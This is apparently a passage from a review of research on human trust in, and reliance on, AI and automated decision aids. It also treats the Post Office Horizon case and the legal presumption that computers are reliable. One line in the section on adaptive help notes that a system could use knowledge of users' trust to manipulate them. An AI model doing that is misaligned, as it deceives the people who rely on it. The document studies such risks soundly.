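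| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confidently wrong answer had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five or more such answers, people mostly relearned how to read the system's confidence scores, and their guesses improved again towards the end, but their bets barely rose. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the system, but participants could also bet that the system was wrong, so a small bet may show that a participant doubted her own ability to tell when it was right.

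Some asymmetry between losing and regaining trust is reasonable. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be either sound (right 98% of the time) or faulty (right 70% of the time). A faulty system is 15 times as likely as a sound one to give a wrong answer (30% against 2%), but a sound system is only 1.4 times as likely as a faulty one to give a right answer (98% against 70%). A right answer is therefore much weaker evidence than a wrong one, and the user would need about eight right answers to make up for one mistake, since 1.4⁸ is roughly 15.

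That doesn't fully explain what happened in the game. After the five bad answers, participants saw 45 normal questions. About 13 of the answers were wrong, and none of those had a score above 55%, so people had plenty of evidence that the scores were a good guide again. But nobody told them the bad spell was over, and after one bad spell, people may reasonably expect another. It is hard to say how cautious they should have been without knowing how likely they thought another bad spell was.

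Loss of trust can also spread from one kind of question to another. In another version of the experiment, participants answered both maths and trivia questions, but the confidently wrong answers were all of one kind. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that kind and about 0.5 cents on the other, so people's trust was only partly specific to the kind of question, a property Lee and See call functional specificity. Muir and Moray's operators had also become suspicious of a second function of a component when the first one failed, though not of independent components. Whether it is a mistake to let distrust spread in this way depends on how the system works. Errors in maths may be evidence of how reliable the trivia answers are if one model produces both, but probably aren't if the answers come from two separate models behind the same screen.

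### When an error happens, and how bad it is

Two errors can lower a system's accuracy equally but have very different effects on trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators or social-media moderators. Each watched an image classifier label 14 pictures. The classifier made either no mistakes or a single false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point in between. An earlier group had rated some of the false alarms as severe and others as mild.

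At the end, people rated their trust from 1 to 5. Those assigned to severe errors averaged 3.03, and those assigned to mild ones averaged 3.27. One participant wrote that the system had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error did. In the military scenario, trust was about 0.85 points lower after a severe error at the end than after no error. In the social-media scenario, none of the differences between individual conditions was statistically significant.

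That participant wasn't necessarily miscalibrated. A false alarm that could get someone killed matters more than one that hides a harmless photograph, so people have good reason to consider more than accuracy. They have less reason to care whether the error came first or last, since the classifier had the same record either way. But people gave their ratings right after the last picture, when those who saw the error first had since seen 13 correct answers and those who saw it last had seen none. A few more pictures might have narrowed the difference in ratings.

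The statistical evidence is also fairly thin, with only about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions. When Freel and colleagues excluded people who had seen no errors, severity and timing still had separate effects, but the interaction between them was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

Findings differ on whether early or late errors damage trust more. Freel and colleagues cite one experiment in which a robot's failure at the end of a task lowered trust more than an earlier failure, and another in which severe errors at the beginning did more harm. Rittenberg and colleagues' results also suggest that a bad start is hard to overcome. How often a system fails early on may explain part of the difference. One mistake followed by 13 right answers can look like bad luck, and some participants in the social-media scenario said they had come to think better of the classifier. A system that is wrong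 about half the time at first gives people much stronger evidence that it isn't worth using.

In the flight simulator, people did too little about the system's failures, while in the betting game they remained cautious long after the failures had stopped. The most likely reason for the difference is that the researchers pointed out every error in the betting game, while people in the simulator had to find the errors themselves. If so, people may trust a system for too long when they don't see its errors, and take too long to trust it again after errors they do see. Which is the bigger danger in a workplace would then depend on how soon people there find out about a system's errors.

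### When the cases are unfamiliar

A system can also become less reliable because the cases it receives change, as in the distribution shifts described earlier. This is harder for people to notice because the system itself looks the same. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* is about how people rely on machine-learning models under covariate shift. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) built such a shift into three prediction tasks.

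In the first task, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the third, they guessed someone's profession from an online biography. The researchers trained simple models for the first two tasks only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the model for the third only on longer biographies. The models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on younger defendants than on older ones, and about 7 points less accurate on short biographies than on long ones. For each task, 1,296 people recruited online each judged ten cases like those in the model's training data and ten from the younger defendants or short biographies it had left out.

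In the pretrial task, people's predictions matched the model's about 10 points less often for younger defendants, and people agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions. But agreement also fell among people who never saw the model's predictions and were making their own judgements. So the drop is not good evidence that people noticed the model was less reliable for younger defendants and became more suspicious of it.

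With the biographies, agreement with the model was slightly higher for the unfamiliar cases, by less than 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts didn't give people enough information to feel sure of their own answers, so they turned to the model. But people who worked alone did better on the short biographies than on the long ones (68% against 64%), which casts some doubt on this explanation, though they may have felt less sure without being less accurate. Although people agreed with the model more when it was less accurate, relying on it was still reasonable because it was more accurate than they were, at 77%.

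In the pretrial task, the model was right more often than people working alone when the defendants were older, by 68% to 61%. It lost that advantage with younger defendants, where it was right 55% of the time and people were right 56% of the time. Liu and colleagues had hoped that people would make up for the model's weakness on unfamiliar cases. The gap between the model alone and people with its help did shrink, but people did not significantly outperform the model in any of the three tasks. Part of the gap may have closed because the model got worse.

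These experiments show how people handle unfamiliar cases, but not whether someone who had used a model for a year would notice that its cases had gradually changed. The participants used the model for only a few minutes, and most probably had no fixed idea of how good it was.

### Whether experience and expertise help

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that experts as well as novices become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. The flight simulator results are consistent with the review, since the gap between people with steady and alternating aids grew as they gained experience.

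The review also covers *automation bias*, which leads people to make two kinds of error with an imperfect decision aid. They may miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out, or they may follow advice that is wrong. A doctor could overlook a fracture that a program failed to mark, or treat a patient for a fracture the program marked by mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey find automation bias in both experts and novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and they conclude that training and instructions can't prevent it. They think that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend largely on where people direct their attention. If that's right, it helps explain why knowing more isn't enough, since an expert can judge a scan better than a novice only if she looks at it properly.

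Knowing about AI doesn't seem to protect people much from following bad recommendations either. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people with different levels of knowledge about machine learning followed incorrect recommendations, even when they would normally have got the task right alone and had information suggesting that the recommendation was less trustworthy. Telling people about a system's training data, design or performance made them follow its recommendations more often, whether right or wrong. The study suggests that skill in maths and logic may matter as much as basic knowledge of machine learning.

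Expertise still helps, because people need to know a subject to recognise a plausible mistake in it. Rittenberg and colleagues' finding about self-confidence also hints that people who are sure of their own skills may respond more to changes in a system. But confidence isn't the same as skill, and a confident person can also reject good advice. A hospital shouldn't assume its most senior doctors will be the first to notice that a system has started to fail.

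### From the laboratory to work

Systems usually fail far more often in laboratory studies than at work. The better of the two constant aids in the flight simulator missed a fault every five minutes on average. A good system in a hospital or cockpit might go for months without a serious failure, so people would have much longer to get used to it. Parasuraman and his colleagues suggest that complacency could still do harm after the total failure of an aid that had been 99% or 100% reliable, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They found no difference between aids that caught 56% and 87.5% of faults, so we can't tell from their results how much worse, if at all, people would do with a nearly perfect one.

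People at work may also react differently to errors they do see. Players in the betting game bet a few cents at a time, learned each result immediately, and finished in about seven minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps between uses might weaken strong trust or mistrust. But a nurse who has seen a system harm a patient might remember it for the rest of her career. The game shows that mistrust can last for 45 questions after its cause is gone, but it didn't test whether mistrust would last until the following month.

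It is also unclear how far the newer experiments apply to language models. Dhuliawala et al. and Freel et al. simulated their AI systems, and Liu et al. used simple linear models. Each system gave a label or short answer to a question the researchers had chosen. People who use language models mostly choose their own questions and get fluent paragraphs in reply, often with no confidence score. This may make wrong answers harder to spot, which would put these users in a position more like that of the people watching the gauges. But they can also ask follow-up questions, which nobody in these experiments could do.

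The findings on complacency are the most likely to apply outside the laboratory, because they match real cases. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were professionals with strong reasons to stay on course, but the ship ran aground before they noticed that their navigation system had failed. The exact numbers aren't a sound basis for predicting how many failures a particular group of nurses or pilots would catch.

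After noticing a failure, the operator still has to deal with it. Bainbridge (1983) points out that when an operator has to take over from automation, something has probably gone wrong with the process itself. She may need to do unusual things to control it, so she needs to be more skilled and have less other work than average. In the flight simulator, people had more work when they had to take over, because they suddenly had all sixteen faults to find every ten minutes instead of two or seven, and they still had to hold the target steady and keep the tanks at the right level.

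## What helps people question a system at the right moment?

To correct a system's mistake, a user has to notice that something may be wrong, stop to think about it, and judge the answer correctly. If she manages each step 70% of the time, she corrects about 34% of the mistakes (0.7³). A remedy that raises only one of these rates to 90% raises the share she corrects to just 44%. It therefore helps to know which step a remedy acts on.

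### Noticing that something has changed

Some programs can warn users that an input is unlike the data a model was trained on. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested such warnings on models that classify skin lesions, classify lung sounds, and detect Parkinson's disease from a person's movements. Users would need the warnings for all three models. The skin model was right 92% of the time on images from its own dataset but 74% on a similar collection, and when given photographs of faces, it labelled every one a vascular lesion. The lung model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2% on recordings from a different source.

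The researchers set three existing detectors to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then measured the share of unfamiliar inputs each caught. The best two caught at least 95% of irrelevant inputs, such as faces and everyday sounds. They mostly did much worse when the input was the right kind but came from another source. They caught 10% and 26% of the images from the other skin collection, and 46% and 42% of the lung recordings, but both caught at least 98% of the movement data from another Parkinson's dataset.

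People may miss such changes too, since lesion images from a different camera can look ordinary. If 100 of every 1,000 images came from the other skin collection, the better detector would flag about 26 of them, along with 45 familiar images. A detector that checks only inputs can't detect a concept shift, where only the right answers change.

Park and colleagues also turned the detectors' output into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 and showed it to 192 members of the public beside simulated test results. The score had a medium effect on people's trust in the results (r = 0.39) and a small effect on their willingness to make a medical decision (r = 0.18). The decisions were hypothetical, and the scores were always appropriate for the inputs. High scores raised trust more than low scores lowered it, so a detector that missed a change and showed a high score could leave people worse off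 than no detector.

Another kind of warning responds to the user's behaviour. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, asked 70 people to look for potholes with a simulated drone, either by hand or with the drone's automatic inspection. A simple cue appeared when someone's choices suggested too much or too little trust, and it significantly improved calibration in both cases. But a program needs a good estimate of how well the drone is doing to detect that a person is relying on it too much.

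That estimate is harder to get outside a simulator. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions that estimates both how much a user trusts it and how trustworthy it is, and intervenes when the two are too far apart. Across fifteen sessions, the researchers observed corrections in six cases of over-trust, and the gap narrowed after the corrections in all six. With so few cases and no comparison group, this is weak evidence that the corrections worked. The chatbot's estimate of its own trustworthiness also started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task, and a human observer had to supply the later evidence.

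### Making people stop and think

A person may see a warning and carry on anyway. *Cognitive forcing functions* interrupt quick, habitual decisions so that people think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI system, which identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time, offered suggestions and explanations. Some people saw these immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. People picked the right ingredient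 to remove this often:

| Help | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Advice and explanation, with forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to think harder reduced the share of wrong AI suggestions they followed from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong, and forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy on the rest from roughly 72% to 67%. If so, it also led people to reject some correct suggestions.

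Participants also found the systems with forcing more complex. Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chooses the design its customers prefer may protect them least. People who enjoy mental effort gained more from forcing. When the advice was wrong, they got the whole replacement right 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. For people who enjoy mental effort less, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant.

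Interrupting people only when they seem likely to need it can reduce these drawbacks. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), educated members of the public answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients. Each person made 30 decisions, first alone and then with a simulated assistant's advice. After each decision, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant out of 10.

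As trust rose, over-reliance increased (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 across the three versions of the experiment) and under-reliance fell (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations use averages at each level of trust, so trust would predict a single decision less well. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Some of this is unavoidable, because people who follow more advice will tend to follow more bad advice as well as more good advice. A better test of an intervention is whether people make more accurate decisions.

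The adaptive help did well by that test. The assistant explained why its answer might be right when a user's trust was 4 or lower, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a version with a real language model, a small one from 2024, people's accuracy at these moments rose from 58% to 68%. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also helped in the science task, but a message at low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not.

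Timing seems to matter. Doctors who saw supporting explanations every time made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. In one version, reasons for doubt also backfired when an overconfident assistant gave them every time.

However, each condition had only 20 or 30 people, and few workplaces could copy the method because users rarely report their trust after every decision or learn the right answer immediately. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each person's decisions, but none of their methods was good at identifying moments of high or low trust. They also acknowledge that high trust may be appropriate if the system is much better than the user, and that a system could use knowledge of people's trust to manipulate them.

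### Judging the answer

Someone who has stopped to think still needs a way to tell whether the answer is right. Explanations don't always help. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. UC Irvine (2025) describes research in which people had more confidence in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even if the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the wording better reflected the model's own confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only while the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which may no longer be true when the model is given different kinds of cases.

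Training people to find a system's mistakes has had disappointing results. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a system that was right on eight of every ten. Participants judged two sets of ten reviews, and between the sets most of them "debugged" the system on eight others. They corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, said whether its advice was right, and then received feedback on their answers. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

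After debugging, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. They accepted less of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes, but were no better at keeping their own right answers when the system was wrong.

The researchers suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early may have discouraged people from relying on it. The system was wrong on half of the practice cases but only a fifth of the others, which probably contributed. Anyone who took the practice cases as representative had good reason to trust the system less. But the changes in reliance and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups that debugged and the control group, so the experiment is better evidence that debugging failed to help than that it did harm.

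*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling people about a system's limitations had little effect. In the experiment, 418 people in the UK assessed an AI system's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Beforehand, some saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones or both, and some also learned that blurring or rotating an image could greatly change the prediction. The examples made no reliable difference to trust calibration. People who learned about the limitations rated individual predictions differently from the group that got the least information, but the effect on calibration was inconsistent. The two groups' general trust in the system didn't differ once the researchers accounted for earlier attitudes.

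Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since participants never learned which predictions were right. The set of cases participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust ratings were, while what they had learned beforehand explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this to mean that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. That may be partly true, but the sets also differed in accuracy, so people who gave every set the same rating would be well calibrated on some sets and badly calibrated on others even if they noticed no difference in quality.

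Displays of a system's uncertainty have also had mixed results. *Trusting AI*, by Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel, found that visual displays can raise trust, mainly among people with negative attitudes to AI, but higher trust isn't necessarily better calibrated. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that how finely a display breaks down a language model's uncertainty affects whether people verify its answers. *More is not better*, a 2026 article by Ojewale and others, cited by Benk and Sokol, links visual uncertainty cues to the "fragility" of trust calibration.

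*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares three ways of presenting a language model's advice. Highlighting uncertainty had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice. A disclaimer about relying on the model improved appropriate reliance, but only on law school admission questions. Leaving the model's answer implicit helped people rely on themselves in both tasks studied, but they took significantly longer. All three methods reduced over-reliance partly by making people less willing to accept good advice.

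### When people make the results worse

A person who rejects good advice after seeing a system fail may be showing *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst and colleagues used this term in 2015 for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a human forecaster. The participants in the hotel review experiment would have scored 80% if they had always followed the system, but they averaged 64%. They estimated that the system had been right on fewer than six reviews out of ten and that they had done better.

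Human intervention often lowers accuracy in other experiments as well. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to do better than both when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was better. Decision-making tasks showed losses, while content-creation tasks had significantly better results.

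People with AI still typically do better than people alone, as Buçinca and colleagues point out. But the experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems have since become better than people at more tasks. If the pattern holds, people's corrections may now lower accuracy in more kinds of work than before.

These averages are a strong argument against letting people override a good system whenever they feel uneasy. They are weaker evidence about what people should do after conditions change, because experiments usually test people and the system under the same conditions throughout. In Park and colleagues' tests, the lung model was right only 2% of the time on unfamiliar recordings, so a doctor with almost no skill could have done better by ignoring it.

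### When a challenge is worth making

A challenge is worth making when the expected loss it avoids is greater than the cost of checking plus the expected harm of wrong overrides. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *s* the chance that a check would correct a wrong answer, and *f* the chance that it would overturn a right one. Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *H* the harm from overturning a right one, and *c* the cost of the check. Then a challenge pays if

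p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H

In the invented example from earlier, a system was wrong on 2% of usual cases and 40% of unusual ones, and reviewers caught 80% of errors but overturned 10% of right answers. Suppose a mistake in either direction counts as a loss of 100 and a check as a loss of 1. Checking a usual case then prevents an expected loss of 1.6 but adds one of 10.8, so it does more harm than good. Checking an unusual case prevents an expected loss of 32 and adds one of 7. The loss prevented equals the loss added when the answer has about a 12% chance of being wrong.

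Making the reviewers more careful would help more than making their checks cheaper. If they wrongly overturned only one right answer in twenty, the chance of error above which an answer is worth checking would fall from 12.2% to 7%. Halving the cost of a check would lower it only to 11.7%. This is a reason to judge a remedy by how it affects good advice as well as bad, which the experiments on forcing and debugging allow us to do.

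The threshold also depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose missing a case of sepsis does 1,000 units of harm and treating a healthy patient does 100, with everything else the same. A nurse should then question a reassuring result if it has more than about a 1.4% chance of being wrong, but an alert only if it has more than a 56% chance of being false. Many alerts would meet even that higher threshold, since at least 74% of the patients the updated Epic model flagged at the settings described earlier didn't have sepsis.

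A user seldom knows how likely an answer is to be wrong, but a warning can help her estimate it. In the example with 1,000 skin images, suppose the model is wrong on 26% of unfamiliar images and 8% of familiar ones, whether or not the detector flags them. About 15% of its answers on flagged images would be wrong, compared with 9% on the rest. If her threshold for checking is 12%, she should check only the flagged images. So even a weak detector can make checking worthwhile, though 88 of the 98 errors would be among the images she didn't check.

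The rule so far includes only a check's effect on the case at hand. A check can also show that a system has changed, which may matter for thousands of later cases. Each month, a hospital could compare 50 randomly chosen answers with the correct diagnoses once those were known, without letting the reviewers override anything. If the system's accuracy were 94%, the reviewers would expect to find three errors, and if it had fallen to 79%, ten or eleven. These checks would take time, but they couldn't lead to a wrong override, and nobody would have to become suspicious first.

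A person deciding whether to raise a doubt may also face personal consequences that the hospital doesn't consider. A nurse who expects a reprimand for stopping to check may stay silent even when the benefit to the patient would far outweigh the delay.

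## When is it safe for people to question a system?

A nurse's doubt about an alert does a hospital little good unless it leads someone to check. The earlier argument, that trust needs a way to reopen the question and act on the answer, therefore depends on what happens to people who object. Questioning is safe under five conditions:

1. The person can see grounds for doubt, such as a result that conflicts with what is in front of her.
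2. She has standing to raise it, so the rules entitle her to object and oblige someone to respond.
3. Nobody punishes her for raising it, even if she turns out to be wrong.
4. Her objection reaches someone able to check it, who has the records, the skill and enough independence to report a fault.
5. The work can pause, or fall back on another method, while that person checks.

The need for a way to pause a system or work without it is easy to overlook. The Michigan hospital could switch off its sepsis model because its staff could still look for sepsis themselves. If they had forgotten how, the hospital would have had to keep relying on a model it doubted or go without sepsis alerts.

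One missing condition can prevent a safe check even when the other four hold. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the rest, about 59% of well-founded doubts lead to a safe check (0.9⁵). If one holds only 10% of the time and the others stay at 90%, the figure drops to about 7%. Having many people watch helps only if they face separate obstacles. If twenty people each have an independent 7% chance of getting a fault checked, the chance that at least one succeeds is about three in four. But if they all work for an employer that never looks into complaints, none of them will succeed.

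### The Horizon case

Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, a company owned by the British government. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Horizon is a well-documented case of a computer system that people in authority presumed to be right, though it isn't AI. Much of the evidence comes from a group action in which 555 sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run local branches, sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser gave two main High Court judgments in 2019, *Post Office Group Litigation* on the sub-postmasters' contracts and *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*, known as the Horizon Issues judgment, on the software.

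At the end of each trading period, a sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock in her branch and compared them with Horizon's figures. If she had less than Horizon showed, the difference was a shortfall. Some of these shortfalls were false. Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry* reports that sub-postmasters had to pay back money they had never taken.

Usually the screen showed how much was missing but not why, and Horizon didn't alert sub-postmasters to its bugs. A few errors were easier to spot. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to transfer £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen didn't respond properly, so she kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving her £24,000 short on paper. She could see four identical entries for one bundle of cash. A sub-postmaster who saw only an unexplained shortfall might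 just as easily have suspected her assistant or herself.

From 2005, Horizon also gave a sub-postmaster no way to record that she disputed a shortfall. Before then, she could put the disputed sum into a suspense account while someone looked into it, but the Post Office removed that option from the software. After that, she had to either make up the difference at once or "settle centrally", which turned it into a debt to the Post Office, before she could move on to the next trading period. To object, she had to telephone a helpline. Many people who couldn't pay signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could open the next morning, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

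Jo Hamilton, one such sub-postmaster, ran a village branch in Hampshire. She rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and followed the instructions, and the shortfall doubled. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft.

Complaints seldom reached anyone who would check them properly. Pamela Stubbs disputed a series of shortfalls, and her Member of Parliament intervened. She said the Post Office had promised him "a full investigation", but neither of them received the results. The High Court found, on the evidence at trial, that the investigation had consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". Fraser said this was not an investigation in any normal sense of the word.

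Fujitsu also held the records that could have settled many disputes. Its engineers kept a Known Error Log, which described faults in Horizon and how to deal with them, but sub-postmasters couldn't see it. Many of them later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble. Each complaint therefore looked isolated, though together they would have been strong evidence of a fault.

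City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports the public inquiry's finding that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction. About 236 went to prison, and the Post Office wrongly suspended thousands of others or ended their contracts. Other accounts give more than 700 convictions, partly because some count only the cases that the Post Office brought. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that the inquiry also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what they had suffered.

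Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the version of Horizon used until 2010 could make errors. He wrote that the Post Office nevertheless, for all practical purposes, "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The High Court rejected that fiction in its Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019. It found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The expert witnesses for both sides had agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs with lasting effects on branch accounts. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. He held that the original version of Horizon was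 not "remotely robust". The version that replaced it in 2010 was better but still had significant faults, and only the version introduced in 2017 was much more robust.

In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, the claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), say the judgment shows the importance of a realistic case with carefully considered expert and factual evidence. Hardly any sub-postmaster could have produced such evidence alone. Producing it took 555 of them, an expert and years of argument over disclosure. The Post Office paid £58 million to settle, but most of it went on legal fees, according to City AM.

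All five conditions failed together in the Horizon case, or nearly so, which makes it hard to say which failure did the most harm. It is also an extreme case, because an organisation determined to deny a fault can defeat almost any procedure for reporting one. But it does show that access to the error records made the difference in the end. Sub-postmasters had been complaining for well over a decade, and they won after their own expert was able to examine those records.

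### The presumption that computers work properly

When the Post Office took a sub-postmaster to court, the law made her objection harder to prove. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use documents it produced. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* explains that Parliament repealed that section, and that since 2000 the courts have presumed a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change. The Post Office began prosecuting people on Horizon evidence the year the change took effect.

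A defendant was allowed to rebut the presumption by showing that Horizon had gone wrong. But PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025) observes that the person who has to challenge the computer is often the one who knows least about it. The defendant's best evidence was in Fujitsu's error log, and she could hardly ask for the relevant entries without knowing what they were.

Courts don't see a random sample of what computers produce, which weakens the case for presuming that a computer worked because most computers work most of the time. In an invented example, 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, which makes 120,000 balances a year. For every 10,000 balances, the software creates one false shortfall, and theft or carelessness creates three real ones. That makes 12 false shortfalls and 36 real ones a year. The software gets 99.99% of balances right, but a court that blamed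 the sub-postmaster for every shortfall would be wrong a quarter of the time. In the Horizon trial, the Post Office's expert argued that a bug was very unlikely to explain any particular claimant's losses, because there had been millions of monthly accounts. Fraser rejected his analysis.

The old rule might not have saved the sub-postmasters either. Courts had come to apply section 69 loosely, and in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. A witness from Fujitsu could probably have given a similar assurance about Horizon. The Ministry of Justice blames the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. It accepts, though, that a change could make it easier for defendants to question computer evidence. Both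 points seem right. Moving the burden to the prosecution would help most if prosecutors had to disclose error records as well as provide a witness's assurance.

The ministry is also worried about delay, because many prosecutions involve thousands of digital documents and proving that every device worked could take a long time. In January 2025 it published a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which has since closed. According to PLC Magazine, the ministry proposed that the presumption, perhaps in a revised form, would still cover evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages, but not evidence that software generates, including the output of AI. A prosecutor relying on generated evidence might then have to prove that the software worked.

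Horizon shows how hard it could be to distinguish what software calculates from what it records. The software calculates a branch's balance from a list of transactions, which looks like a simple record. In Dalmellington, three of the four transfers on that list had never happened.

Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, told the ministry that the burden should move to prosecutors and software developers. It also wanted prosecutors to acknowledge that the known error rates of such technology can be important evidence for the defence. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to bring back section 69. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported her, and its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) cites deepfakes and other AI evidence as a further reason to bring the section back. The amendment, whose text is in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*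 (2026), would have required prosecutors to offer a "reasonable demonstration" that the relevant hardware and software were reliable.

The presumption was still in force when the House of Lords returned to the subject on 10 March 2026. Peers expected the government to change the rules of criminal procedure rather than the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence against them. New rules of procedure would meet her objection only if they gave defendants that access.

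The inquiry hasn't finished either. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers compensation and the human impact of the scandal. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July 2026 that he would publish the other five volumes together and was "still some months away" from doing so. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, citing a BBC report, gives early 2027 as the expected date. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

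The Post Office may not have changed its attitude completely. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which also appears to have been faulty. The Post Office opposed the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. Lord Beamish complained in the March debate that the company was still arguing that the computer couldn't be wrong.

### Why people stay silent

Most employers don't prosecute staff who object to a computer's output, but a much milder penalty can be enough to keep people quiet. Let *b* be what a nurse gains personally if she raises a doubt and turns out to be right, and *k* what she loses if she turns out to be wrong. If she considers only her own interests, she will speak up when the probability that she is right is greater than

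k / (b + k)

If being wrong harms her nine times as much as being right benefits her, she needs to be more than 90% sure that the system is wrong before it is worth her while to speak up. In the invented example from the last section, it was worth checking any answer with more than about a 12% chance of being wrong. So she would keep quiet about doubts between about 12% and 90%, even though the hospital would want to hear them.

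The management researcher Amy Edmondson has studied how this kind of fear affects teams. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight hospital units and found more recorded medication errors in the better-led ones, the opposite of what she had expected. A colleague who didn't know the figures then observed the units and interviewed their staff. In the units with more recorded errors, nurses tended to talk about mistakes openly, while nurses elsewhere feared blame and kept quiet. The most likely explanation is that the better-led units reported more of their errors, not that they made more, though eight units are too few to be sure. A manager who judges an AI system by the number of complaints could likewise wrongly conclude that it works best where staff are most afraid to complain.

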